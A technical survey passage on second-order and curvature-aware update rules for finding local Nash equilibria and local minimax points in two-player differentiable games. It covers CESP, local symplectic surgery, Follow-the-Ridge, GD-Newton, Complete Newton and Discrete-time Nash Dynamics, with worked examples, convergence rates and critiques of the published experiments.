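The first four corrections fail on Example 2 because they counter the circling with terms such as γJᵀJ and λAᵀA, which are positive whatever the sign of a player's own curvature. To avoid the false equilibrium, an update must use each player's own Hessian separately from the coupling, as several methods from 2018 onwards do.

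## 2018 to 2022: updates attracted only to local Nash equilibria

From 2018, several researchers set the stricter requirement that a critical point should attract the update if and only if it is a strict local Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, every strict local Nash equilibrium attracts GDA, but so do some false equilibria, such as the origin in Example 2.

Aiming only at strict equilibria excludes little in theory. Mazumdar and Ratliff proved in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* that in almost all zero-sum games, every local Nash equilibrium is strict and persists under small changes to the objective.

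Updates can converge to a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium even when one player moves much faster than the other. Mazumdar and colleagues showed this with f = x²/2 + xy + y²/20, where x minimises and y maximises. The only critical point is the origin, which is not a local Nash equilibrium because, with x fixed at 0, f is smallest at y = 0. If x moves much faster, it settles at −y before y changes noticeably. The slope of f in y is then −y + y/10 = −0.9y, so y shrinks to zero and x follows. Consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment also converge to the origin.

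### CESP: an extra step along negative curvature

Adolphs, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Local Saddle Point Optimization*, kept the gradient step and added a second step for any player whose own cost curves downward. They called the method CESP, for curvature exploitation for the saddle point problem. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of x's own-player Hessian, v its eigenvector of length 1, and ρ a Lipschitz constant for that Hessian. If λ < 0, the update for x is

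x ← x − η∇ₓf − s(|λ|/2ρ)v,

where s is 1 or −1, matching the sign of vᵀ∇ₓf, so the extra step never starts uphill. If λ ≥ 0, the extra step is zero. The rule for y is the same with −f in place of f.

Along a step of length |λ|/(2ρ), the curvature can change by at most |λ|/2, so it stays negative and x's cost keeps falling. Adolphs and colleagues prove that, for small η and with y held fixed, the combined step lowers x's cost by at least |λ|³/(24ρ²).

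Their stability result has three parts:

- The extra step never opposes the gradient step, so the two cannot cancel. A point is therefore stationary only if ω = 0 and neither player has negative curvature. If the own-player Hessians are also invertible, the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium.
- Near a strict local Nash equilibrium both players' curvatures are positive, so CESP is identical to GDA and converges for small enough η.
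- At a false equilibrium with negative curvature the extra step has a definite length, so iterates that start close enough leave the neighbourhood in one step.

Adolphs and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee that CESP converges at all. In Example 2 the curvature is constant, so any positive ρ is valid. With ρ = 1 and η = 1/6, the iterates from (1, 0) end up circling the origin at distances of roughly 2 to 4, which is acceptable because the game has no equilibrium. In Example 1 neither player has negative curvature, so CESP is identical to GDA and needs the same 463 steps per digit.

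Without the invertibility condition, CESP can converge to a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium. Changing x's term in Example 2 to −x⁴/4 gives f = −x⁴/4 + 3xy − 3y²/2. The origin is still a maximum of x's own cost, but the curvature there is zero. Near the origin, the extra step has length 3x²/(2ρ), which shrinks faster than x and is too small to offset the gradient steps toward the origin, so CESP converges there.

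Finding v takes repeated Hessian-vector products. Adolphs and colleagues use power iteration and quote a bound of (L/γ) log(k/δ²) products, where L is the largest curvature, −γ the negative eigenvalue, k the number of variables and δ the probability of failure. For a million variables, L = 100, γ = 1 and δ = 1%, the bound is about 2,300 products. Both players need this search at every step.

In their first experiment, x minimises and y maximises

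f = 2x² + y² + 4xy + 4y³/3 − y⁴/4.

This function has three critical points, but only (−2 − √2, 2 + √2) is a local Nash equilibrium. With step size 0.001, GDA converged to the false equilibrium at the origin from many starting points, and adding random noise to the gradients did not prevent this. Noise helps in ordinary minimisation because saddle points repel gradient descent, but this false equilibrium attracts GDA. CESP always reached the true equilibrium.

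They also trained a small neural network to classify 569 breast cancer samples while an opponent increased the weight of the samples the network classified badly. Where the gradient was nearly zero, the smallest eigenvalue of the network's own-player Hessian was positive with CESP but not with plain gradient steps. In a third test, they trained a GAN with one hidden layer of 100 units on images of handwritten digits, using Adagrad, a common first-order optimiser, with and without the extra step. CESP reduced the minimising player's negative curvature faster and with fewer spikes, but the smallest eigenvalue ended at zero instead of above it. The result that almost all games have strict equilibria therefore gives little assurance for neural networks, whose Hessians are often singular.

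### Local symplectic surgery

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry's 2019 method, local symplectic surgery (LSS), removes the coupling from the linearised dynamics instead of adding an escape step. Up to a constant factor, its continuous flow is

dz/dt = −(ω + Jᵀv), with v = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀω.

Here λ is a smooth function of z that is zero where ω = 0 and positive elsewhere, so v exists even where J is singular. The vector v is the negative of the Levenberg-Marquardt step.

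Near a critical point z* with an invertible J, write e = z − z*. To first order:

1. The game gradient is ω = Je.
2. Since λ vanishes at z*, v = (JᵀJ)⁻¹JᵀJe = e.
3. The direction is therefore ω + Jᵀv = (J + Jᵀ)e.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixed derivatives cancel in J + Jᵀ = 2S, leaving only the own-player Hessians. This matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the flow does not circle near the critical point. The eigenvalues are twice those of the own-player Hessians, so they are all positive exactly when the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

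In Example 2, J + Jᵀ = diag(−2, 6). Under the flow, y shrinks as e^(−6t) but x grows as e^(2t), so the false equilibrium repels trajectories from almost every starting point. In Example 1, J + Jᵀ = 2I, so the flow goes straight to the equilibrium.

If J is invertible and λ is negligible, then ω = Jv, so the LSS direction is −(J + Jᵀ)v = 2Sd, where d = −v is the Newton step. LSS therefore multiplies each player's part of the Newton step by twice that player's own Hessian, which keeps the step's direction where the curvature is positive and reverses it where the curvature is negative. At (1, 0) in Example 2, the Newton step is (−1, 0), which leads straight to the false equilibrium, while the LSS direction is (2, 0), which points away from it.

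### The rate that the linearisation implies

A finite step z ← z − η(ω + Jᵀv) multiplies a small error by I − η(J + Jᵀ) = I − 2ηS. Suppose that the own-player Hessians at a strict local Nash equilibrium have eigenvalues between m and M. The best step size is η = 1/(m + M), and each step then multiplies the error by at most

(M − m)/(M + m).

Convergence is linear, at the rate of gradient descent on a single function with condition number M/m, regardless of the strength of the coupling. In Example 1, m = M = 1, and one step with η = 1/2 reaches the equilibrium. If the players' own curvatures range from 0.1 to 10, each step removes 2% of the error, and each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about 115 steps. Each step requires a linear solve, as in Newton's method, which converges quadratically to a nearby critical point, whether or not that point is a local Nash equilibrium.

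Later authors noted that the original papers on CESP and LSS do not analyze convergence rates. Mazumdar and colleagues added rates for structured classes of zero-sum games in the 2025 journal version of the LSS paper.

Removing the coupling can also be a disadvantage because coupling can help convergence. In the game f = x²/2 + 3xy, f has no curvature in y. GDA still converges to the Nash equilibrium at the origin for small steps, because the coupling lets the curvature in x damp the motion of both players. For LSS, J + Jᵀ = diag(2, 0), so y hardly moves. Wang and Chizat proved that gradient dynamics in zero-sum games converge locally even when S is only partly positive, if S is nonzero and the eigenvectors of A are in general position relative to the directions where S vanishes.

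### Avoiding the matrix inverse

To avoid a linear solve at every step, Mazumdar and colleagues update v alongside z:

z ← z − a(ω + Jᵀv)

v ← v − b[Jᵀ(Jv − ω) + λv]

For fixed z, the second line is gradient descent on ½‖Jv − ω‖² + ½λ‖v‖², whose minimiser is the v needed for the flow. The ratio a/b must tend to zero so that v changes much faster than z and stays close to this minimiser. They prove that, if the iterates stay bounded, they eventually follow the continuous flow even with noisy estimates. The estimates must be unbiased, so the factors Jᵀ and J in JᵀJv must be estimated from independent batches.

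In a zero-sum game, each iteration needs three HVPs, one each for Jv, Jᵀ(Jv − ω) and Jᵀv. Mazumdar and colleagues count two for Jv alone, but one is enough if we reverse signs as described earlier. If an HVP takes as much computation as three gradients, an iteration takes as much as about ten gradients. That is comparable to the symplectic adjustment, but this method may need many more iterations, because the convergence rate of v depends on the condition number of JᵀJ, which is the square of J's.

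Example 1 is the easiest case for v, since JᵀJ = 101 I and b = 1/101 finds the minimiser in one update. But the z update still uses the v computed from the previous point. With a = 0.08, close to the best value, the error shrinks by about 9% per iteration, so each further digit of accuracy takes about 25 iterations, or 250 gradients. Simultaneous GDA takes 463 steps per digit, and well-tuned alternating GDA takes about 12. Updating v before z removes the delay, and a = 1/2 then reaches the equilibrium at once, but only because all the singular values of J are equal.

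### Points where LSS stops without a vanishing gradient

LSS can also stop where ω is not zero, if Jᵀv equals −ω. Mazumdar and colleagues assume there are no such points and call this assumption mild in high dimensions, because the coincidence is so specific. With λ negligible, the formula 2Sd implies that this can happen only where an own-player Hessian is singular in the direction of the Newton step.

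Such points can persist when the game changes slightly, and they can attract. Consider

f(x, y) = x³/3 − x² + 3xy − y²/2.

Its two critical points, at x = 0 and x = −7, are both false equilibria. Player x's own curvature is 2x − 2, which is zero at x = 1. At the point (1, 1/3), ω = (0, −8/3) and v = (8/9, 0), so Jᵀv = (0, 8/3), which cancels ω. From a start near the origin with x slightly positive, the flow leaves the false equilibrium as intended, then converges to (1, 1/3). Player y could still raise f by moving, since the slope of f in y there is 8/3. A small change to the coefficients, or a small positive λ, shifts this point without removing it.

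Mazumdar and colleagues also give a version without the assumption. It adds a bounded, time-varying term, for example one proportional to cos t, that vanishes only where ω = 0, so no other point can be stationary. If the added term is weak, however, the iterates oscillate around an attracting point like (1, 1/3). A solver can detect this failure from ‖ω‖, as it can with spurious minima of the merit function.

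The guarantees are local in other ways too. LSS can enter a limit cycle far from any critical point, and it can diverge even when the game has an equilibrium.

### Experiments with LSS

The first experiment used the function

f(x, y) = exp(−0.01(x² + y²))[(0.3x² + y)² + (0.5y² + x)²].

Four critical points attract the gradient flow, and three of them are local Nash equilibria. Simultaneous gradient steps converged to any of the four, depending on the starting point. The LSS flow converged only to the three equilibria and approached them without circling.

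The version that updates v alongside z used fixed step sizes of 0.004 for z and 0.005 for v. While v was still inaccurate, the iterates behaved like those of GDA and began to circle the false equilibrium, but they left once v had converged. False equilibria are saddle points of the LSS flow, so they can still delay LSS.

The second experiment used the same kind of eight-cluster GAN task as Mescheder and colleagues' test of consensus optimisation, with networks of the same size and equally long training. Mazumdar and colleagues show results from three random initialisations. LSS learned all eight clusters each time. Simultaneous gradient steps learned all eight once, learned five once, and once collapsed to producing only part of the distribution.

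These runs do not test the theory closely. The step size was 0.0002 for the players, which used RMSProp, and 0.00001 for v, but the proof requires v to have the larger step size. Mazumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the step sizes violate their assumptions. They also judged the results by the generated samples, which cannot show whether the networks had reached a local Nash equilibrium. A 2024 paper on a Gauss-Newton method with the same aim used CESP and LSS as baselines.

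### General-sum games and Double Follow-the-Ridge

In a general-sum game the linearisation of LSS is still J + Jᵀ, but the mixed derivatives no longer cancel. In the earlier game with shared cost x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2, J + Jᵀ has eigenvalues 6 and −2, so LSS moves away from the strict local Nash equilibrium at the origin, as gradient descent does. CESP fails too, because neither player has negative curvature, so it reduces to gradient steps.

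If J + Jᵀ is positive definite, so are its diagonal blocks, which are twice the own-player Hessians. Any critical point with an invertible J and a positive definite J + Jᵀ is therefore a strict local Nash equilibrium. LSS thus accepts no false equilibria here, but it misses the equilibria where the coupling makes J + Jᵀ indefinite.

*Finding and Only Finding Local Nash Equilibria* (Bao and Zhang, 2022) proposed Double Follow-the-Ridge for two-player general-sum games. It builds on Follow-the-Ridge, a method from *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (2019) for games where one player leads and the other follows. The follower adds a correction to its gradient step that cancels, to first order, the effect of the leader's move on the follower's gradient. In the double version, both players act as followers.

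One way to write this uses the earlier notation, where gᵢ is player i's gradient, Hᵢ its own-player Hessian and Cᵢ the matrix of mixed derivatives of its cost:

d₁ = −ηg₁ − H₁⁻¹C₁d₂ and d₂ = −ηg₂ − H₂⁻¹C₂d₁.

Multiplying each equation by the player's own Hessian and collecting the terms in d gives

Jd = −ηDω,

where D is the block-diagonal matrix of H₁ and H₂. Near a critical point, where ω = Je to first order, the step multiplies the error by I − ηJ⁻¹DJ. The matrix J⁻¹DJ has the same eigenvalues as D, whatever the coupling. They are real, and all are positive exactly when the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium. This argument never uses the zero-sum structure.

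In the shared-cost game, D = I, so a single step with η = 1 is the Newton step and reaches the equilibrium. In Example 2, the eigenvalues are −1 and 3, so the false equilibrium repels the iterates. Each step takes one linear solve with J and one product with each own-player Hessian. With a fixed small η, convergence is linear and its rate depends on the spread of the own-player curvatures, as with LSS.

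Bao and Zhang also show that changing the preconditioner gives a family of methods with the same guarantee. In the form above, we can replace each gᵢ by Mᵢgᵢ with Mᵢ positive definite, which preserves the signs of the eigenvalues. Suppose η = 1 and Mᵢ = |Hᵢ|⁻¹, where |Hᵢ| is the own-player Hessian with its negative eigenvalues replaced by their absolute values. Near a strict local Nash equilibrium, the update is then exactly Newton's method and converges quadratically. At a false equilibrium with invertible own-player Hessians, it doubles the error in some direction. This choice is hard to use for large networks because it requires computing |Hᵢ|⁻¹.

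The workshop paper tested Double Follow-the-Ridge on two simple examples. *Finding and Only Finding Differential Nash Equilibria* (Bao and Zhang, 2023) extended the tests to a range of small zero-sum and general-sum games and simple GAN tasks.

However, in the shared-cost game, Double Follow-the-Ridge converges to a saddle point of the common cost, the kind of local Nash equilibrium that Letcher and colleagues reject.

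## 2019 to 2021: Newton steps when one player moves first

The methods in the previous section reject the origin of Example 2 because x's own cost has a maximum there. Rejecting it is correct if x can move while y stays fixed, but not if x has to move first and y replies. In Example 2, f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 3xy − 3y²/2, so y's best reply to any x is y = x. Player x therefore faces the cost f(x, x) = x², which is smallest at the origin.

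### Strict local minimax points

Suppose x leads and y follows in a zero-sum game, and let r(x) be y's best reply to x near a critical point. As before, P and Q are the second derivatives of f in x and in y, and B contains the mixed ones. Because r(x) is a best reply, ∇ᵧf(x, r(x)) = 0 for every x nearby. Differentiating this in x gives r′ = −Q⁻¹Bᵀ.

The leader's effective cost is φ(x) = f(x, r(x)). Its gradient is just ∇ₓf, because f has no slope in y along r, and its Hessian is

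T = P + Br′ = P − BQ⁻¹Bᵀ, or f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx.

This matrix is the total Hessian. A critical point is a strict local minimax point if Q is negative definite and T is positive definite. The first condition makes y's reply a strict local maximum of f, and the second makes x's choice a strict local minimum of φ. In Example 2, T = −1 + 9/3 = 2, so the false Nash equilibrium is a strict local minimax point. In Example 1, T = 1 + 100 = 101.

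When Q is negative definite, the term −BQ⁻¹Bᵀ is positive semidefinite, so T is positive definite whenever P is. Every strict local Nash equilibrium is therefore also a strict local minimax point. The converse can fail because the follower's reply may add enough curvature to make T positive definite when P is not.

GDA can fail to converge to minimax points. Wang, Zhang and Ba, in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, give the example f = −3x² + 4xy − y². The total Hessian at the origin is again 2, but both eigenvalues of J are −2, so GDA moves away. If both step sizes are small, GDA converges in this example once y's step size is more than three times x's. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, prove that as this ratio grows without limit, the attracting points become exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from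 critical points where Q is singular. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games*, extend this to convergence from almost every starting point when f is strongly concave in y. The drawback of a large ratio is that the leader, x, moves slowly.

### Nash or minimax?

Jin and colleagues argue that local Nash equilibria are the wrong target for most machine learning problems because the players move in sequence. In adversarial training, one player picks a classifier and the other then picks noise to fool it. In a GAN, the generator comes first and the discriminator then evaluates it. The order matters because min_x max_y f(x, y) generally differs from max_y min_x f(x, y) unless f is convex in x and concave in y.

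They add that Nash equilibria may not exist even in simple games. The function f = sin(x + y) has the same curvature in x as in y, so at each of its critical points one of the players is at its worst choice. If y can reply to x, it can always bring f back to 1, so every point with x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point, though not a strict one.

GANs provide a more practical argument. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, the best discriminator gives every input the same score. The loss then doesn't depend on the generator, so the generator's own Hessian is zero and the point cannot be a strict local Nash equilibrium. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (2021) that such a solution is still a strict local minimax point if the coupling has full rank and Q is negative definite.

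Their smallest test case shows this in full. The data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The generator shifts Gaussian noise by a vector η, and the discriminator applies a sigmoid to a linear score with weights ω. At the solution η = ω = 0,

P = 0, Q = −Σ/2, B = −I/2 and T = Σ⁻¹/2.

This point is still a Nash equilibrium, though not a strict one. The generator cannot change the loss when ω = 0, and the discriminator cannot raise it when η = 0. The zero Hessian is therefore an argument against requiring strictness more than against Nash equilibria.

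Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) provide stronger evidence in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. They found that GANs trained with simultaneous gradient steps can converge to points that are minimax but not Nash, because the generator could still improve while the discriminator stayed fixed. Both networks performed well at these points.

In a second application from Zhang and colleagues, an adversary shifts each training sample and incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance. The trained model's Hessian is often singular, but they prove that the solution is a strict local minimax point if the penalty is large enough and the coupling between the model and at least one sample has full row rank. No single sample can meet the rank condition when the model has more parameters than the sample has entries, but the same proof works if the couplings of all the samples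 together have full rank.

The argument for Nash equilibria applies when the follower cannot reply to the leader's move, as when two drivers merge at the same moment and neither sees what the other does before acting. In Example 2, x lowers its loss by 1/2 if it moves one unit from the origin while y stands still, but raises it by 1 if y sees the move and answers it. The origin is therefore a solution only if y can see x's move and respond. It also matters that x leads. If y led, x would want to move as far from the origin as it could, and the origin would not be a solution.

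When the players have different cost functions, the leader's best choice need not be a critical point. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one commits first, it produces 1/2, the other replies with 1/4, and the leader earns 1/8. The leader's own gradient is not zero there, because it would gain by producing less if its rival's output stayed fixed. A method that solves ω = 0 therefore cannot find this outcome. Fiez and colleagues instead have the leader follow the total gradient, which includes the effect of the follower's reply.

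Jin and colleagues show that a game may have no local minimax point, and that a global one need not be a critical point. For f = 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π, the global minimax points are (0, π) and (0, −π). At (0, π), f increases with x, but the minimising player cannot gain by decreasing x, because the other player would switch to a y near −π.

### Follow-the-Ridge

The points (x, r(x)) form a ridge in the landscape of f, and every local minimax point lies on one. A GDA step from the ridge moves x and leaves y behind. Wang and colleagues correct this by adding the change in y's best reply that the leader's step causes:

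x ← x − ηₓ∇ₓf

y ← y + ηᵧ∇ᵧf + ηₓQ⁻¹Bᵀ∇ₓf

The last term is r′ times the leader's step. To see its effect, place the critical point at zero and let u = y − r(x) be the distance from the ridge. To first order, ∇ᵧf = Qu and ∇ₓf = Tx + Bu, and the update becomes

u ← (I + ηᵧQ)u

x ← (I − ηₓT)x − ηₓBu

The distance from the ridge now shrinks without any influence from x. Once it is negligible, x follows gradient descent on its effective cost φ. For small enough steps, and leaving aside singular cases, nearby iterates converge to the point exactly when Q is negative definite and T is positive definite. Both matrices are symmetric, so all the eigenvalues are real and the players do not circle. Real eigenvalues also allow ordinary momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. Wang and colleagues prove that momentum reduces the number of steps from order κ² to order κ, where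 κ is the ratio of the largest absolute eigenvalue of f's full Hessian to the smallest eigenvalue of T and −Q.

Convergence is linear. Let κ_L be the condition number of T, which describes the leader's problem, and κ_F that of Q, which describes the follower's. With the best step sizes, the error factor is the larger of (κ_L − 1)/(κ_L + 1) and (κ_F − 1)/(κ_F + 1).

In small tests, Follow-the-Ridge behaved as the theory predicts. On f = −3x² + 4xy − y², it converged to the minimax point at the origin, as did consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment, while GDA and two of its variants diverged. On f = 3x² + 4xy + y², where y = 0 is the worst reply to x = 0, every method except Follow-the-Ridge converged to the origin.

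Zhang and colleagues credit the idea behind Follow-the-Ridge to Yuri Evtushenko, whose two 1974 papers defined local minimax points, gave the second-derivative conditions for them, and described a continuous version of the method. Evtushenko also described its mirror image, in which the leader follows the total gradient ∇ₓf − BQ⁻¹∇ᵧf and the follower takes plain gradient steps. The two methods have the same eigenvalues near a solution, so they converge there at the same rate. Jin and colleagues say Evtushenko's general definition is not truly local, but it gives the same strict local minimax points as theirs.

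### GD-Newton

If the follower's problem is badly conditioned, Follow-the-Ridge returns to the ridge slowly. GD-Newton, from Zhang and colleagues, replaces the follower's gradient step with a Newton step taken after the leader has moved:

x ← x − η∇ₓf(x, y)

y ← y − Q⁻¹∇ᵧf(x, y), using the new x

In a quadratic game, this puts y exactly on the ridge. From then on, each step multiplies the leader's error by I − ηT, so the convergence rate doesn't depend on the follower's condition number. With the best step size, the error factor per step is (κ_L − 1)/(κ_L + 1). When κ_L = 10 and κ_F = 10,000, Follow-the-Ridge takes about 11,500 steps for each digit of accuracy, while GD-Newton takes between 11 and 12.

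Near a solution, one Newton step for y achieves as much as an unlimited number of gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that GDA with k ascent steps per descent step approaches the same leader's factor as k grows, if the step size suits both players. But when Q is badly conditioned, the necessary k is very large.

But the Newton step for y, like any Newton step, ignores the sign of the curvature. Follow-the-Ridge moves away from critical points where y is at a minimum of f, but GD-Newton converges to them whenever T is positive definite.

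### Complete Newton

GD-Newton still slows down when T is badly conditioned. Complete Newton therefore gives the leader a Newton step on its effective cost as well:

x ← x − T⁻¹∇ₓf(x, y)

y ← y − Q⁻¹∇ᵧf(x, y), using the new x

Zhang and colleagues prove quadratic convergence near a strict local minimax point. Their bound links each error to the two before it,

eₖ₊₁ ≤ C(eₖ² + eₖ₋₁²),

so it guarantees a doubling of the correct digits every two steps rather than every step. The guarantee holds within a distance of 1/(3C). Since C contains products of the players' condition numbers, poor conditioning no longer affects the rate but can make the region of fast convergence very small.

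This method is close to the Newton step for ω = 0. Eliminating y's step from the Newton equations gives Tdₓ = −(∇ₓf − BQ⁻¹∇ᵧf) for the leader. Complete Newton omits the second term, which is almost zero when the previous step has left y near the ridge. The term is present in an algorithm that Evtushenko proposed in 1974:

dₓ = −T⁻¹(∇ₓf − BQ⁻¹∇ᵧf), dᵧ = −Q⁻¹∇ᵧf − Q⁻¹Bᵀdₓ.

Zhang and colleagues note that Evtushenko stated the method's quadratic convergence rate without explicitly proving it. But the method solves the Newton equations for the stacked gradients one block at a time, so the standard proof applies.

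Complete Newton and Newton's method differ little on the cubic game f = x³/3 + x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2. From (1, 0), Complete Newton's first step lands 9.9 from the equilibrium, because y moves to its best reply. Its next three steps land at distances of 0.094, 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, almost the same distances as Newton's method reached one step earlier. In Examples 1 and 2, all three leader-follower methods reach the origin in two steps with the best step sizes, because each player has only one variable and both condition numbers are 1.

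Like Newton's method, Complete Newton can converge to any type of critical point. The cubic game's false equilibrium, (−101, −1010), is not a minimax point either, because T = −101 there. Follow-the-Ridge and GD-Newton move away from this point, but Complete Newton converges to it when started nearby.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with the function f = (x² + 1)(2 + sin y). The function has a strict local minimax point at (0, π/2) and a local minimum at (0, −π/2), where y could raise f by moving in either direction. Both of their methods converge to the local minimum if they start close to it, whereas the first-order methods they tried always escaped it.

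### What a step costs

None of these methods needs to form a matrix. Suppose the leader has n variables and the follower has m, and conjugate gradients take p iterations to solve a system with Q. Computing T⁻¹∇ₓf directly with an iterative solver would require solving a system with Q at every iteration. Zhang and colleagues instead solve one system with H, the Hessian of f in all variables, because the upper left block of H⁻¹ is T⁻¹. This takes q iterations.

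| Method | Work per step, up to a constant | Local rate | Conditioning that slows it | Critical points that attract it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Ridge | n + mp | Linear | Leader's and follower's | Q negative definite, T positive definite |
| GD-Newton | n + mp | Linear | Leader's | T positive definite |
| Complete Newton | (n + m)q + mp | Quadratic | Neither | All |

The table assumes accurate solves, short enough gradient steps, and invertible Q and T.

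The second-to-last column describes the number of steps, not the total work. Poor conditioning still affects p and q. The solver in these experiments worsens the conditioning by treating each system as a least-squares problem, which squares the condition number. MINRES would suit Complete Newton better.

### Experiments on Gaussians and digits

Zhang and colleagues first tested the Gaussian game described above, with Σ equal to the identity and then to diag(1, 0.05). Most methods converged at similar speeds in the first case. In the second, GDA and Follow-the-Ridge slowed down, while GD-Newton did not. Complete Newton reached the limit of double precision within a few iterations in both cases.

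The result for GD-Newton depends partly on the step sizes, which were 0.05 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. By the rate formulas, its error factor is 0.975 in both cases, because the smallest eigenvalue of T is always 1/2. For Follow-the-Ridge, the factor rises from 0.975 to 0.9875, which doubles the number of steps. But T = Σ⁻¹/2 and Q = −Σ/2 have the same condition number. In the second case it is 20, so with the best step sizes GD-Newton and Follow-the-Ridge would both have an error factor of 19/21, or about 0.90. This experiment therefore shows a real advantage only for Complete Newton.

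In a second test, the generator had to learn a covariance of diag(1, 0.04). This test separated the methods better because the follower's condition number exceeded 10,000. Again, only GD-Newton and Complete Newton stayed fast. But each player had just four variables, so conjugate gradients could in principle solve any system with Q in four iterations, no matter how badly conditioned it was.

The larger tests started from networks that GDA had already trained, because Newton steps need a start near a solution. For a mixture of eight Gaussians, both networks had three hidden layers of 256 units, with several hundred thousand variables in all. GD-Newton and Complete Newton quickly reduced the gradients, and the discriminator ended up giving a probability of 1/2 almost everywhere. Under Follow-the-Ridge, the gradients fell very slowly or not at all. Complete Newton needed damping and took only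 a tenth of each leader step, which rules out quadratic convergence because at least 90% of the leader's error remains after each step.

The digit test used images of zeros and ones, and networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. GDA oscillated, and the other methods started from its output. Complete Newton used 16 conjugate-gradient iterations for the discriminator and 8 for the generator.

| Method | Seconds per epoch |
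|---|---|
| GDA with 20 ascent steps per descent step | 2.78 |
| GD-Newton | 4.46 |
| Total gradient for the leader | 6.08 |
| Follow-the-Ridge | 6.22 |
| Complete Newton | 7.04 |

Complete Newton took 2.5 times as long per epoch as GDA, but its gradients still shrank fastest in wall-clock time, with GD-Newton second. The other methods in the table converged slowly or not at all. The digits from the two Newton-type methods looked at least as good as those from the other methods.

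A falling gradient is weak evidence that these methods have found a minimax point, because they can converge to many other kinds of critical point. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked eigenvalues when they trained a GAN on a mixture of three Gaussians, using two hidden layers of 64 units per network. Follow-the-Ridge recovered all three clusters, even when it started from networks on which GDA had failed. At the end of training, T had no negative eigenvalues and Q had no positive ones, as a minimax point requires. On images of the digits 0 and 1, with networks of the same size as in the later test, Follow-the-Ridge reduced the gradients faster than GDA over 100,000 iterations, but not to zero, and the generated images differed little between the two methods.

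### Looking for a local Nash equilibrium with these methods

All three methods converge to any strict local Nash equilibrium when started close enough to it, so they can quickly produce a candidate. The candidate then needs a separate check of both own-player Hessians, P and −Q, for instance with the Lanczos iteration described earlier. After Follow-the-Ridge converges, Q should already have the right sign, which leaves the leader's Hessian P in doubt. After GD-Newton or Complete Newton converges, the signs of both Hessians are in doubt.

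This check is still needed when T is large and positive. Because P = T + BQ⁻¹Bᵀ and the second term is never positive when Q is negative definite, strong coupling can make T positive even when the leader is at a maximum of its own cost, as in Example 2. In the covariance test, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the generator's own Hessian was negative definite at the solution. The simpler Gaussian game does have an equilibrium, but the check cannot confirm it because P is zero.

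If P has a negative eigenvalue, a small move along the corresponding eigenvector is not enough to continue the search, because the iterates will return to the rejected point.

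## 2024: a Gauss-Newton method that rejects false equilibria

A solver that reaches a critical point by Newton steps and finds negative own-player curvature there needs a different update to leave. Gupta and colleagues proposed one for zero-sum games. Damped Gauss-Newton steps first bring the players close to a critical point. A second update, Discrete-time Nash Dynamics (DND), then converges to the point if it is a strict local Nash equilibrium and moves away from it otherwise. They named the combination SecOND and its extension to constrained games SeCoND.

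### Discrete-time Nash Dynamics

DND starts from the Gauss-Newton step d, which solves JᵀJd = −Jᵀω. It then solves a second linear system for the step p that the players take:

(J + Jᵀ)p = d, followed by z ← z + αp,

where α is the step size. Near a critical point z* with an invertible J, write e = z − z*. To first order:

1. The game gradient is ω = Je, so the Gauss-Newton step is d = −e.
2. The DND step is therefore p = −(J + Jᵀ)⁻¹e. Changes in the matrices themselves do not matter at this order, because they multiply ω, which is zero at z*.
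3. Each update multiplies the error by I − α(J + Jᵀ)⁻¹.

In a two-player zero-sum game, J + Jᵀ contains only the own-player Hessians, each multiplied by 2. For each eigenvalue λ of these Hessians, (J + Jᵀ)⁻¹ has a real eigenvalue 1/(2λ) with the same sign. When no λ is zero, DND with small enough steps converges to the critical point from nearby starts if every λ is positive, and moves away from it for almost every nearby start if any λ is negative. So only strict local Nash equilibria attract DND.

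Local symplectic surgery (LSS) has the same property because it multiplies the Newton step by twice the own-player Hessians, while DND divides by the same matrices. At (1, 0) in Example 2, the DND direction is (1/2, 0). Like the LSS direction, it points away from the false equilibrium.

DND takes more computation than LSS because, after the Newton step, it needs a linear solve with each own-player Hessian, while LSS needs only a product with each. But LSS can stop where ω is not zero because an own-player Hessian maps the Newton step to zero. DND avoids this problem, since its step is zero only if d is zero.

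But DND has trouble at the same places, because it divides by a curvature close to zero. In the earlier example of this weakness, f = x³/3 − x² + 3xy − y²/2, DND also drives x towards 1, where the curvature of f in x is zero. As x gets close to 1, its steps become very long, and it jumps back and forth across 1, sometimes landing far away.

### The slowest direction is the steepest one

At a strict local Nash equilibrium, one DND step multiplies the error in the direction with own-player curvature λ by

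1 − α/(2λ).

This factor gets closer to 1 as λ increases, so DND is slowest where the curvature is highest, whereas gradient descent and LSS are slowest where the curvature is lowest.

An earlier version of the paper bounds the rate using the smallest eigenvalue instead. For own-player curvatures of 1 and 100, the table compares the factor at the smallest eigenvalue with the factor that determines the actual rate.

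| Step size α | Factor at λ = 1 | Factor at λ = 100 | Steps per digit of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 459 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 229 |
| 3.96 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 115 |

With α = 2, using the smallest eigenvalue in the convergence factor would imply convergence in a single step, but 99% of the error in the steep direction remains after that step. DND still converges linearly, but the factor has to use the largest eigenvalue as long as the step is short.

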